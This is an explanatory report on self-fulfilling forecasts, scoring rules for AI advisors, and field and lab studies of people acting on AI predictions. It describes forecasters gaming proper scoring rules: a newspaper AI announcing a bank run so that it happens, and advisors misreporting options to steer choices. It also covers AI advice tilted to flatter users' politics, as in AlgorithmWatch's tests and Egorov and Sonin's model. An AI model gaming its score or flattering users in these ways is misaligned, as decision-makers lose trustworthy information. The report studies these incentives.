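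The forecaster can avoid this by making two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both are correct whatever officials decide, but only if the forecast affects cases solely through their decision. If people read the forecast and stay home on their own, the number of cases without distancing again depends on the forecast. The forecaster must also know what distancing causes, which may differ from what has usually accompanied it.

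Correct forecasts then exist, but the forecaster may still gain by lying about an option to keep officials from choosing it. Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing only the avoidable part of the error, which they call the divergence. For the Brier score, this is the error from miscalibration, (f − p)², where f is the forecast and p is the true probability. The penalty leaves out the error from uncertainty, so the forecaster doesn't gain when officials choose a more predictable option.

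Since the decision-maker doesn't know p, she has to estimate the divergence from repeated trials. If an option succeeds in a share p̂ of n trials, the estimate is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for luck. Suppose ten towns adopt option A and it succeeds in five. A forecast of 0.5 then gets a penalty of −0.028, and a forecast of 0.7 gets 0.012. If A's true chance of success is 0.5, these penalties would average 0 and 0.04 over many sets of ten towns.

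The method needs at least two comparable trials of an option, which is a problem for a national law that Congress passes only once. It also removes the reason to lie about A without giving the advisor a reason to tell the truth. An advisor who reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B has an expected divergence of zero, the same as an honest advisor, so the advisor is indifferent between lying and honesty. The false report still leads the decision-maker to choose B. If every option has some chance of being chosen, the false report leaves the advisor worse off, but then the decision-maker is randomizing again.

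### How far from the truth a forecast can lie

Many public forecasts are still single numbers that people react to directly. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) calculated how dishonest a forecaster would be if they maximized their expected score on such forecasts. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once people have read it.

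In the paper's main example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each match the resulting chance of a run. But the AI gets the lowest expected squared error by announcing that a run is certain. The chance of a run is then 94.6 percent, and the expected error is 0.054. An honest forecast of 10 percent has a higher expected error, 0.09, but the bank usually survives.

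Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when people's reactions vary smoothly and without a special pattern, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 1. They also proved a limit on its error for a yes-or-no event under the Brier score. If raising the forecast by one point changes the real probability by at most L points, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most L times its distance from 50 percent. The biased coin from the theory of feedback reaches this limit. Its L is 0.3 and its best-scoring forecast is 75 percent, 25 points from the middle, so the error can be at most 7.5 points. The coin comes up heads 67.5 percent of the time, which is 7.5 points below the forecast.

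They then simulated 948 random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, which is like moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases. Real reactions may be much weaker or stronger than the simulated ones, so these figures show that the error can be substantial but not how large it usually is.

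For yes-or-no events, a different proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the decision-maker likes, but only by penalizing mistakes much more heavily at some forecasts than at others. Under the rule in the proof, keeping the error within one percentage point when L is 0.5 requires the penalty for a small mistake to be about 65 times as large near a forecast of two-thirds as near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

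### Forecasts made as if nobody will read them

Another approach is to score the forecaster only when its forecast can't influence the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) applies this to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally a device erases the answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle receives a score only when this happens. Its best strategy is therefore to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts because the oracle's reward doesn't depend on what happens when people read its answer.

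Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the idea in a simulation in which an oracle forecast companies' profits. When people read the forecast, a company earned 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct once people read it. The oracle's errors shrank to zero for forecasts that were erased, but not for those that people read.

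The drawback of really erasing forecasts is that the decision-maker sometimes has to act without advice. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids this with a design that erases forecasts only in the world model the system uses for planning. It also notes that people who ask about future risks want answers that will prove false because somebody acts on them. An as-if-unread forecast suits that purpose well, because it describes the danger they want to prevent.

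Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such a forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it, which may be of little use to people who know they will read it. This objection is strongest when the forecast directly changes the outcome, as with investors and a company. It is weaker when conditional forecasts affect the outcome only through the decision-maker's choice, because option A, if chosen, then has the same chance of success whether or not anyone reads the forecast. But erasure scoring still has a gap for advice, because the oracle is scored only when the decision-maker chooses without its help. Its forecasts for options that nobody would choose unaided are therefore never scored.

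A developer might instead tell a predictive model to assume that nobody will see its forecast, but this may not work. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) points out that people rarely ignore powerful forecasting systems, so a world in which they do is probably strange in other ways, and the model would forecast that strange world. Other AI systems may also be trying to predict what this one will say, in which case its forecast would still influence events indirectly, through their predictions.

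Heitzig proposes letting the forecast influence people while giving the forecaster no choice among self-fulfilling answers. Suppose a founder asks about her company's chances, and forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each come true. An oracle that picks one of them partly decides her future, so Heitzig's oracle reports a range set by a fixed rule. Suppose also that the chance would be 40 percent without any forecast, and that people's response to a range always lies between their responses to the numbers in it. The simplest version of the rule then gives 10 to 40 percent. Another version includes every self-fulfilling answer and gives 10 to 90 percent. This treats the optimistic outcomes more fairly but tells the founder very little. Both versions require knowing how people would respond to ranges the oracle has never published.

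*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how the forecaster learns. The proposed system is allowed to predict the effects of its own published answers, but it learns only from a fixed set of data that excludes those effects. Developers also must not select later versions based on what happened after earlier ones were deployed. A company that kept whichever advisor had the best record on real decisions would break that condition, and might end up favoring the advisor that steered its clients toward predictable failures.

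Bengio and colleagues proved that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if dangerous predictors are very rare to begin with and nothing in the training favors them. They argue that both conditions are plausible, but have not shown that a working system meets them. Their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or the misuse of accurate forecasts.

### Options that are not on the list

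These results take the list of options as given, so they leave out options that nobody has proposed. Suppose a third option, C, would succeed with probability 0.8, but nobody has drafted it because the people who write proposals expected the advisor's conventions to count its costs and ignore most of its benefits. The table shows what an honest advisor would expect to receive for each option under four kinds of reward, if the decision-maker could take that option.

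| Reward | A (50%) | B (10%) | C (80%, undrafted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Profit on the 100 shares | $12.25 | $0.45 | $31.60 |
| Contest between equally informed forecasters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Divergence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under any of these rewards, an advisor can forecast A and B honestly without anyone raising C. The decision-maker then takes A and succeeds half the time, although C had an 80 percent chance of success.

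The rewards do differ in whether the advisor would gain by mentioning C. It would gain nothing in the contest or under divergence scoring. It would gain under the Brier score, but only because C is more predictable than A, so an option with a 20 percent chance of success would be just as attractive to the advisor. Only the shares give the advisor a reason to look for better options. This helps only if the decision-maker lets the advisor propose options as well as judge them. CBO, for example, avoids combining these roles by making no recommendations.

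Randomization may even shorten the list. If every listed option has some chance of being chosen, a cautious decision-maker will leave off anything dangerous, including options that might have proved good on closer study. Unless the decision-maker adjusts the advisor's pay for the number of options, the advisor may also prefer a short list, because its expected total error rises from 0.34 with A and B to 0.50 when C is added.

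A list of options can also be too vague. Hudson describes a diner who asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about their dishes. The forecaster can then influence what the diner orders, perhaps by predicting a disappointing meal so that the diner picks something cheap. Hudson proposes listing the options in more detail and searching them efficiently. In the contest, the decision-maker can repeatedly split the list in half and keep the half with the better option, so finding the best of a million options takes about 20 comparisons.

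This could bring in some proposals that nobody has drafted. A bill with 20 optional provisions has about a million possible versions, and a committee could search all of them without writing each one out. The search will find C if it is one of those versions, but not if it depends on a provision that nobody thought to include.

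## Experiments and field studies of people who act on predictions

The reward schemes in the previous section assume a decision-maker who reads the forecasts and takes the option that looks best. People don't always do this. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,305 participants, in which many people gave up a guaranteed dollar after learning that an AI had predicted their choice, although they didn't know what it had predicted. Naito and Shirado preregistered all four studies, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data.

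### A sure dollar and an AI's prediction

The task is a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. Participants can take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Before they choose, they learn that an AI has already predicted their choice. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. Their choice can't change the contents.

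| Participant's choice | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more whatever the AI predicted. But someone who trusts the AI may expect $3 for taking Box B alone and $1 for taking both. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning because it treats the choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. Naito and Shirado don't consider it irrational.

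In the first study, 100 people heard that an AI had predicted their choice, and another 100 heard that a random wheel had decided what went into Box B. The possible payoffs were the same for both groups. Forty-one percent of the AI group took only Box B, compared with 26 percent of the wheel group (p = 0.025).

In the second study, some of the 601 participants first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot that asked about their attitudes to luck and risk, then said it knew what they would do. The conversation made no significant difference to their choices. Of those who chatted with the AI, 42 percent took only Box B, compared with 45 percent of those who were simply told that an AI had predicted their choice. In the groups with a random generator, 15.3 percent took only Box B.

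Across both studies, about 43 percent of people in the AI groups gave up the dollar, compared with 18 percent in the random groups. The AI multiplied the odds of giving it up by 3.39 (95 percent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't, so they rose by a larger factor than the percentage did.

Naito and Shirado estimate that, compared with always taking both boxes, this reduced earnings in the AI groups by 10.7 percent if Box B is always full and by 42.9 percent if it is always empty. Some people gave up the dollar even with a random device, so the AI accounts for only about 25 of the 43 cents that the average participant lost.

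Participants in the second study had no information about the AI's accuracy, but on average they guessed that it would be right about 62 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for the random generator. Trust in the AI does not fully explain their choices. With these payoffs, evidential reasoning favors taking Box B alone only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and the average guess was below that. People who took only Box B also rated the AI about as accurate as people who took both boxes did.

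Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how closely they tie their final choice to what they expected to choose. Their best statistical model combines evidential and ordinary reasoning, but it fits the data only slightly better than evidential reasoning alone. Some participants seem to have tried to outwit the AI. One expected it to predict a cautious choice and so did the opposite. This made no sense under the rules, because that prediction would leave Box B empty. All participants had passed a comprehension check, but confusion may still explain part of the effect.

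The third study tested whether the effect also occurs in situations without boxes, using 303 people's responses to three imaginary situations. In one, a job seeker has finished interviewing at a company that makes offers only to candidates it predicts won't interview elsewhere. The company has already made its decision. Another firm now offers the job seeker an interview, and accepting it won't affect the first company's decision.

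Across the three situations, people turned down the extra opportunity in 10.6 percent of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7 percent when an AI had made one, and 36.6 percent when human experts had. The effect is therefore not limited to AI predictions, and it was significantly larger for human experts than for AI (p = 0.032). These choices were hypothetical, so they are weaker evidence than the choices with real money.

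### A better record without a better predictor

In the fourth study, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the result after each round. For about half of them, the AI always "predicted" that they would take only Box B, and for the rest it always predicted that they would take both boxes. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although its prediction for each person never changed.

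The increase came from the group for which the AI always predicted both boxes. More of them took both as the game went on, until only 30.6 percent were still taking Box B alone. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people learned to take the sure dollar without considering the prediction, because Box B was empty in every round for this group and taking it alone earned nothing. The study had no group that played five rounds with a random device, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

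The other group's behavior is harder to explain as learning from results. Box B always contained $3 for them, so they could have earned $4 by taking both boxes, but the share who took only Box B stayed about the same. Each time participants took only Box B, they saw that the prediction matched their choice, but not what they would have earned by taking both.

Whatever the explanation, anyone who judged the AI by its record would have thought it was improving, but the participants' average estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 58 percent.

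The experiments used no real predictor. The AI's "predictions" followed a fixed rule, and a system with a proven record might have a larger effect. Participants could win at most $4, and none of them were choosing a policy that would affect other people. Most importantly for this report, the researchers supplied both options. The paper's title refers to a narrowing of the futures people consider, but the studies measured which of the two options people picked, not how many they thought of.

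Advice from an AI doesn't always change what people do with money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and a control group discussed it with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including those who gave the advice. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed donations. Unlike in the box game, where the AI's prediction determined what was in Box B, the advisor had no control over the money.

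### Whether AI widens or narrows the range of ideas

Researchers have to let people invent their own options to find out how AI affects the ones they come up with. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 148 teams of three to design a product. The teams had 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best ones, and 10 to review their work. There were five groups of teams, which could use a language model only during the search, only during selection, throughout, not at all, or during the search with a warning against relying on it too much.

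Teams with early access to AI had about 20 distinct ideas when selection began, compared with about 4 for teams without AI. The early-access teams then cut their ideas to fewer than three proposals. Expert raters scored their work 0.49 points, or 0.83 standard deviations, higher than that of teams without AI.

A larger pool of ideas helps if a team can recognize the good ones. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 4 ideas is on average about 1.0 standard deviation better than a typical one, and the best of 20 is about 1.9 better. The same arithmetic made the lowest of many budget scores misleading, but here the spread reflects real differences in quality rather than the forecaster's errors.

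Teams that got the AI only at the selection stage also used it to produce new options. They submitted 73 percent more proposals than teams without AI, but the experts found no detectable improvement in quality. Huang and colleagues argue that the teams got these ideas too late to compare them with the others. Some went into the final submission almost word for word without ever appearing in the team's chat. The teams also knew that quantity would count toward their score, which gave them a reason to keep extra proposals. A panel of ten AI judges detected the benefit of access to AI, but not the disadvantage of late access compared with early access.

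Other studies reach different conclusions about variety. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), people working without AI produced the most varied product ideas. The second most varied ideas came from having a person choose the problem and an AI suggest the solution. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants read example ideas before thinking of new uses for everyday objects. Here, by contrast, people's ideas were more varied when the examples included AI ideas, though no more creative on average.

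These results are compatible because Huang and colleagues counted the ideas each team had, while the product study measured how similar the ideas were to one another. Each team can have more ideas without there being more variety overall. Suppose ten teams without AI have four ideas each, with no overlap, for a total of 40 different ideas. With AI, each team has 20 ideas, but 18 of them are the same for every team and the other two are unique to that team. The ten teams together then have only 38 different ideas.

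The order of work may matter too. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which writers who consulted a language model before thinking for themselves converged on its suggestions, while those who consulted it afterward did not. The two experiments suggest that people should write down their own ideas first, then ask the AI, and only then start choosing.

AI can also make choices more alike when everyone starts with the same long list. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), people could choose from 150 options in each category, such as movies or books. When AI agents chose for them, the choices were less distinctive and less diverse.

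In all these experiments, the AI suggested ideas or made choices, but it did not forecast how people's own ideas would perform. Participants therefore had no reason to drop an idea because of its likely score, as a congressional drafter might.

### How a medical model can stay accurate while patients do worse

Doctors often use predictions to decide who gets treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can harm patients without the harm showing up in the model's accuracy. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer because of its side effects, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors have shorter predicted survival, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond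 better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would help.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60 patients survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model predicts 60 percent survival for slow-growing tumors and 40 percent for fast-growing ones. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumors no longer get radiotherapy, and 20 more of them die within six months.

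The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the area under a curve that plots a model's rate of correct alarms against its rate of false alarms. It equals the chance that the model predicts a better outcome for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

When the hospital treated everyone, 60 percent of survivors had slow-growing tumors and 60 percent of those who died had fast-growing ones. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of these two shares, or 0.60. After the change, 75 percent of survivors (60 of 80) had slow-growing tumors and 67 percent of those who died (80 of 120) had fast-growing ones. The AUC rose to 0.71 because the policy widened the survival gap that the model predicted between the two groups.

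The table compares this with a policy of treating only fast-growing tumors and with a model that helps doctors prevent heart attacks. For the heart attack model, suppose 100 high-risk patients each have a 40 percent chance of a heart attack, which a drug cuts to 20 percent, and 100 low-risk patients each have a 10 percent chance.

| Policy | Bad outcomes among 200 patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy for everyone | 100 deaths | 0.60 |
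| Radiotherapy only for slow-growing tumors | 120 deaths | 0.71 |
| Radiotherapy only for fast-growing tumors | 100 deaths | 0.60 |
| No heart drug | 50 heart attacks | 0.70 |
| Heart drug for high-risk patients | 30 heart attacks | 0.60 |

The model's AUC rises under the harmful radiotherapy policy and falls under the successful heart policy, so a hospital that kept models only if their AUC rose would make the wrong decision in both cases.

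Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem. A check would reveal an error in the radiotherapy model, which predicts that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumors will survive when only 20 percent now do. But it would also reveal an error in the heart model, which predicts 40 heart attacks among high-risk patients when only 20 occur. If the hospital then retrained the radiotherapy model, the new version would correctly predict 20 percent survival and appear to justify withholding treatment.

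Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the doctors either didn't change treatment or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. They call such a model useless for decision-making. That is slightly too strong, because treating only fast-growing tumors leaves the model calibrated and spares 100 patients the side effects of radiotherapy that wouldn't help them. But the hospital couldn't have chosen this policy from the survival predictions alone, because it also had to know whom radiotherapy helps. That requires conditional forecasts of survival with and without treatment.

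The proofs cover a simple case with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. The paper used simulations and no patient data, so it shows that accurate models can do harm under plausible conditions, but not how often they do. However, doctors do sometimes limit treatment because of a poor prognosis. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment.

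*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines how withdrawing life support from patients in a coma can hide mistaken predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a slower version of this problem, in which a hospital denies a blood-oxygenating machine to any group of patients with a predicted survival rate below 10 percent. If the machine later improves enough to save those patients, the hospital won't find out.

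Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a prediction model by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This measures whether using the model helps patients, which can't be determined from its accuracy.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

When a student is predicted to be at high risk of dropping out, the school is supposed to help, so that the prediction proves wrong. Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Each year the system used more than 40 facts about each student in grades 5 to 8, such as test scores and family income, to estimate the student's chance of graduating from high school on time and label the risk of dropping out low, moderate or high.

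Juan Perdomo and Moritz Hardt, who had worked on the theory of performative prediction, joined others to evaluate Wisconsin's predictions of which students would graduate on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) covers about 215,000 students who had received predictions in eighth grade. Nearly 97 percent of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70 percent of those labeled high-risk. The predictions had an AUC of 0.80.

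The estimates were too pessimistic overall, but they ranked students well, though less fairly between groups. Among students whose true chance of graduating was 80 percent, the system gave White students a score of about 0.35 and others about 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have put White students ahead of others who were equally at risk.

To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students just above and just below the cutoff for a high-risk label. These students were almost identical, but schools had been advised to prioritize those with the label. In a sample of 1,888 students, the label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The system may therefore have helped a good deal or not at all.

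About 11 percent of students were labeled high-risk each year, so even if all of them had gained 4.8 points, the central estimate, the statewide graduation rate of around 90 percent would have risen by only about half a point. The high-risk group would still have been far less likely to graduate than the others, leaving the ranking largely intact. The system's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of whether schools acted on its warnings.

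About two-thirds of districts regularly looked at the predictions, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that schools had no set instructions for acting on them and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. Randomized trials of similar systems elsewhere had modest results. One trial, in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, found a small fall in chronic absence after a year and no effect on suspensions or low grades.

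Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the data and another only on data about schools and districts. Of the 11 percent of students picked out by the full model as most at risk, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those picked out by the simpler model. The researchers argue that help would work about as well for either group, because both contain many students who might otherwise not graduate. However, the simpler model would miss struggling students in good schools.

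This choice may also affect which remedies people consider. A list of students at risk suggests tutoring and counseling, while a list of schools at risk also suggests smaller classes and better buildings. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes." That is plausible, but the study didn't test whether officials given such a list would propose different remedies.

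### Where the laboratory and the field disagree

In the box game, predictions that contained no information raised the share of participants who gave up a dollar by 25 percentage points. In Wisconsin, informative predictions had no clear effect on graduation. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. A participant can leave a box unopened in a second, but graduation depends on years of schooling and on whether the school can offer effective help.

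The studies also differed in whether a rule tied the prediction to a consequence. A rule connected the AI's prediction to the money in Box B, and the hospital in the radiotherapy example had a rule for who got treatment. Wisconsin's schools could ignore a high-risk label, and the people deciding on a donation could ignore their advisor. This fits the British evidence that governments respond more sharply to forecasts under a pass-or-fail rule, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that the rules caused their different results.

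Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a prediction because researchers randomly choose who receives it. These experiments can't show how a minister or a doctor would respond after years of working with the same forecaster. Field studies cover real decisions and results that take years to appear, but they depend on the records people happen to keep. Wisconsin, for example, had graduation records for every student but no systematic record of how schools responded to warnings or which responses they considered and rejected. Laboratory software can save every idea a participant types, including those the team later drops. Huang and colleagues used such logs to trace ideas from the first search to the final proposal. Outsiders can't trace a bill this way because its early drafts are confidential.

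## AI advisors in use: what they forecast and which options they offer

Officials' conversations with AI are hard to trace. In Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* used a freedom-of-information request to obtain seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had typed into ChatGPT, but the government has rejected requests for longer lists as "vexatious." AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes three of the seven, none of which was a request for a forecast. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, why small firms were slow to adopt AI and what "digital inclusion" meant.

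AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, sent similar requests to German ministries. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his official role. But Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day with them, mainly Claude, to organize his thoughts. He gives the model rough ideas, asks for structure and two or three more ideas, and usually repeats this four or five times. At that rate, one session could give him 8 to 15 new ideas. The interview is good evidence that a minister gets options from an AI, although it is not an official record.

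AlgorithmWatch's other examples are weaker. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a pension bill and found its suggested wording astonishing, but he didn't name the tool or say whether any of the wording reached the bill. In April 2025, observers noticed that the formula behind new US tariffs matched what several chatbots suggested for fixing trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove a chatbot was the source. The formula was simple enough that officials could have devised it themselves.

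### Official tools, as announced and as documented

The Decoder's *UK government building AI suite nicknamed "Humphrey" to modernize public services* reported that Parlex, a tool built by the British government, would perform a "parliamentary vibe check" on new laws and spot likely opposition within the governing party. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes the tool more modestly in its official record, *Parlex* (December 2025). Parlex searches debates and written questions for passages close in meaning to a user's query, and a language model, GPT-4o, summarizes them with citations. According to its user guidance, Parlex is "not intended to predict the outcome of bills, policies, or elections."

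DSIT has also published a case study, *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis*, which presents Parlex as a way to learn how Parliament might react to a policy before anyone formally proposes it. The only results come from interviews with three users, who took 1 to 3 minutes to research a member of Parliament and guessed that it would otherwise have taken 30 to 60 minutes. These results are evidence that Parlex saves time, but they don't show whether its forecasts are correct.

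The government's *Building better government* page gives the later status of Parlex and its companion tools. The table compares the early press account with the official descriptions.

| Tool | As first reported | As officially described |
|---|---|---|
| Parlex | Predicts how MPs will respond to new laws | Searches and summarizes what MPs have said; over 700 active users |
| Lex | Analyzes how new laws might play out | Searches existing legislation and court cases |
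| Consult | Improves how government gathers public feedback | Sorts consultation responses into themes; tested on 26 live consultations |
| Redbox | Streamlines ministers' paperwork | A general chatbot for officials, retired in 2025 |

None of the official descriptions in the table mentions forecasts, although DSIT's case study presents Parlex as a way to forecast Parliament's reaction. An official who reads that dozens of MPs have attacked an idea will expect opposition, even if the software's summary isn't labelled a prediction. DSIT reports that teams working on bills use Parlex to gauge sentiment and to make policy "representative of views," and *Building better government* adds that it helps officials refine policy before they introduce it. Both documents describe a change in the options officials consider, but neither gives an example of a proposal that officials changed or dropped.

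Such changes could well be improvements. Ministers might have designed the stricter disability test of March 2025 differently if they had known that their own MPs would force them to remove it in July. But officials might also drop ideas that MPs would have accepted after a proper debate, since past speeches are a poor guide to how people respond to a new argument.

Documents on American bill scoring contain less about AI. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, Swagel told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that CBO buys AI platforms and is developing more governance rules. He did not mention using AI to produce scores. CBO has a reason to try this, because Swagel expected its staff to shrink from 274 to about 268 positions during 2026.

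### How an accurate conditional forecast can mislead

Some funders can already buy forecasts of what their decisions would do. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, introduced a product for them in 2026 with an example of how such forecasts go wrong. In its *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a staff member plays a policymaker deciding whether to back a legislative pause on training the most advanced AI systems. He asks Claude Opus 5 how likely AI is to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damages. The model's estimate is about 62 percent if a pause becomes law before the end of 2026 and about 8 percent if it doesn't.

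The model forecast that a disaster would be almost eight times as likely if a pause passed. It gave a pause only a 1.5 percent chance of passing, and its explanation was that Congress would probably act so abruptly only after a shock, which would also make large damages more likely. The two forecasts therefore reflect the conditions in which a pause would probably pass, and reading them as advice would mistake that difference for the effect of the pause.

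A pause could even reduce the risk and still produce the same two forecasts. As an invented example, suppose there are 100,000 possible futures, divided as follows.

| | Number of futures | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Shock, then a pause | 1,400 | 66% |
| Shock, no pause | 500 | 80% |
| No shock, but a pause | 100 | 6% |
| No shock and no pause | 98,000 | 7.5% |

A pause lowers the risk of disaster whether or not there is a shock. But 1,400 of the 1,500 futures with a pause also have a shock, so 62 percent of those 1,500 end in disaster. Nearly all the futures without a pause have no shock, and about 8 percent of the futures without a pause end in disaster. To find the effect of the pause, the policymaker has to compare the same futures with and without it. Disaster would strike in 7.1 percent of the 100,000 futures if they all had a pause, and in 8.9 percent if none did.

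A forecaster who answered 62 and 8 would be right and would score well under a proper scoring rule, but using those answers to make the decision would be a mistake. CBO's analysts avoid this mistake by comparing two projections that start from the same economy, without asking what must have happened for Congress to pass such a bill.

FutureSearch's remedy is a paragraph of instructions for the forecaster, who is to imagine being in the room with someone about to make a decision and treat each alternative as a separate hypothetical. The forecaster must count other people's reactions, such as follow-on grants from funders who take a public donation as a sign of confidence. Users can change this. For example, if a donor says the gift will be anonymous, the forecast should leave out any such signal. FutureSearch usefully points out that "the effect of a donation" depends on which reactions the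 donor wants to count.

The method requires four conditions:

- A specific person is making the decision.
- That person supplies the relevant context.
- The decision will come soon.
- The decision is hard to reverse.

Each condition removes a reason for the forecaster to speculate about how the decision came about or what will happen to it later. If a committee votes, the forecaster has reason to consider its members' motives, and if the decision is far off, everything that might change first. If the decision is easy to reverse, "no pause this month" may just mean a pause next month.

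Grantmaking fits the conditions well, since a funder has the application at hand and can't easily recover money already sent. Legislation such as a pause usually doesn't, because hundreds of members decide on it and a later Congress can repeal it. FutureSearch acknowledges that it did not fix its own opening example. A finance minister settling a budget comes closer to meeting the conditions, although governments sometimes abandon budget measures within months.

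The evidence for the remedy is thin. FutureSearch cites the track record of its underlying forecaster, a case study by a colleague and its own impression that the system reasons as well as a great human forecaster. It admits that the approach comes from practice rather than theory. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that the added paragraph makes the forecasts estimate effects rather than correlations, because nobody sees what would have happened to a grantee under the other decision. A funder could test this by choosing at random which of several similar applications to fund, then comparing the difference in results between funded and rejected applicants with the difference that was forecast. FutureSearch reports no such test, and it profits if funders trust the product.

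### Advice that fits the user's politics

An advisor may also adjust its forecast to the person who asks. AlgorithmWatch gave a model two emails from the offices of German politicians preparing for a hearing on AI regulation. In each, the office asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model rated strong regulation as better supported in its reply to the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and the case against sweeping regulation as better supported in its reply to the office of Merz, a Christian Democrat. It expressed medium confidence in both replies.

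AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also differed in the worry they described, which was dominant companies in one and the burden of compliance in the other. Either difference could have caused the reversal. The model also had instructions to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. AlgorithmWatch ran only small tests and reports that similar changes often made no difference. Even so, the evidence about regulation was the same for both offices, so at least one of them got a misleading summary.

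*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a theoretical model to explain why user caution doesn't fully solve this problem. In the model, the AI's objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe. Users who don't realize this mistake the flattery for information. Even users who recognize the tilt and discount its predictable part learn less, because the AI's answers depend less on the facts.

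Suppose a minister hopes that a reform will save £5 billion. If the advisor always adds £1 billion to its real estimate, the minister can subtract it. But if the advisor reports £5 billion whenever its real estimate is anywhere from £3 billion to £5 billion, the minister cannot work out the real estimate from the reported figure.

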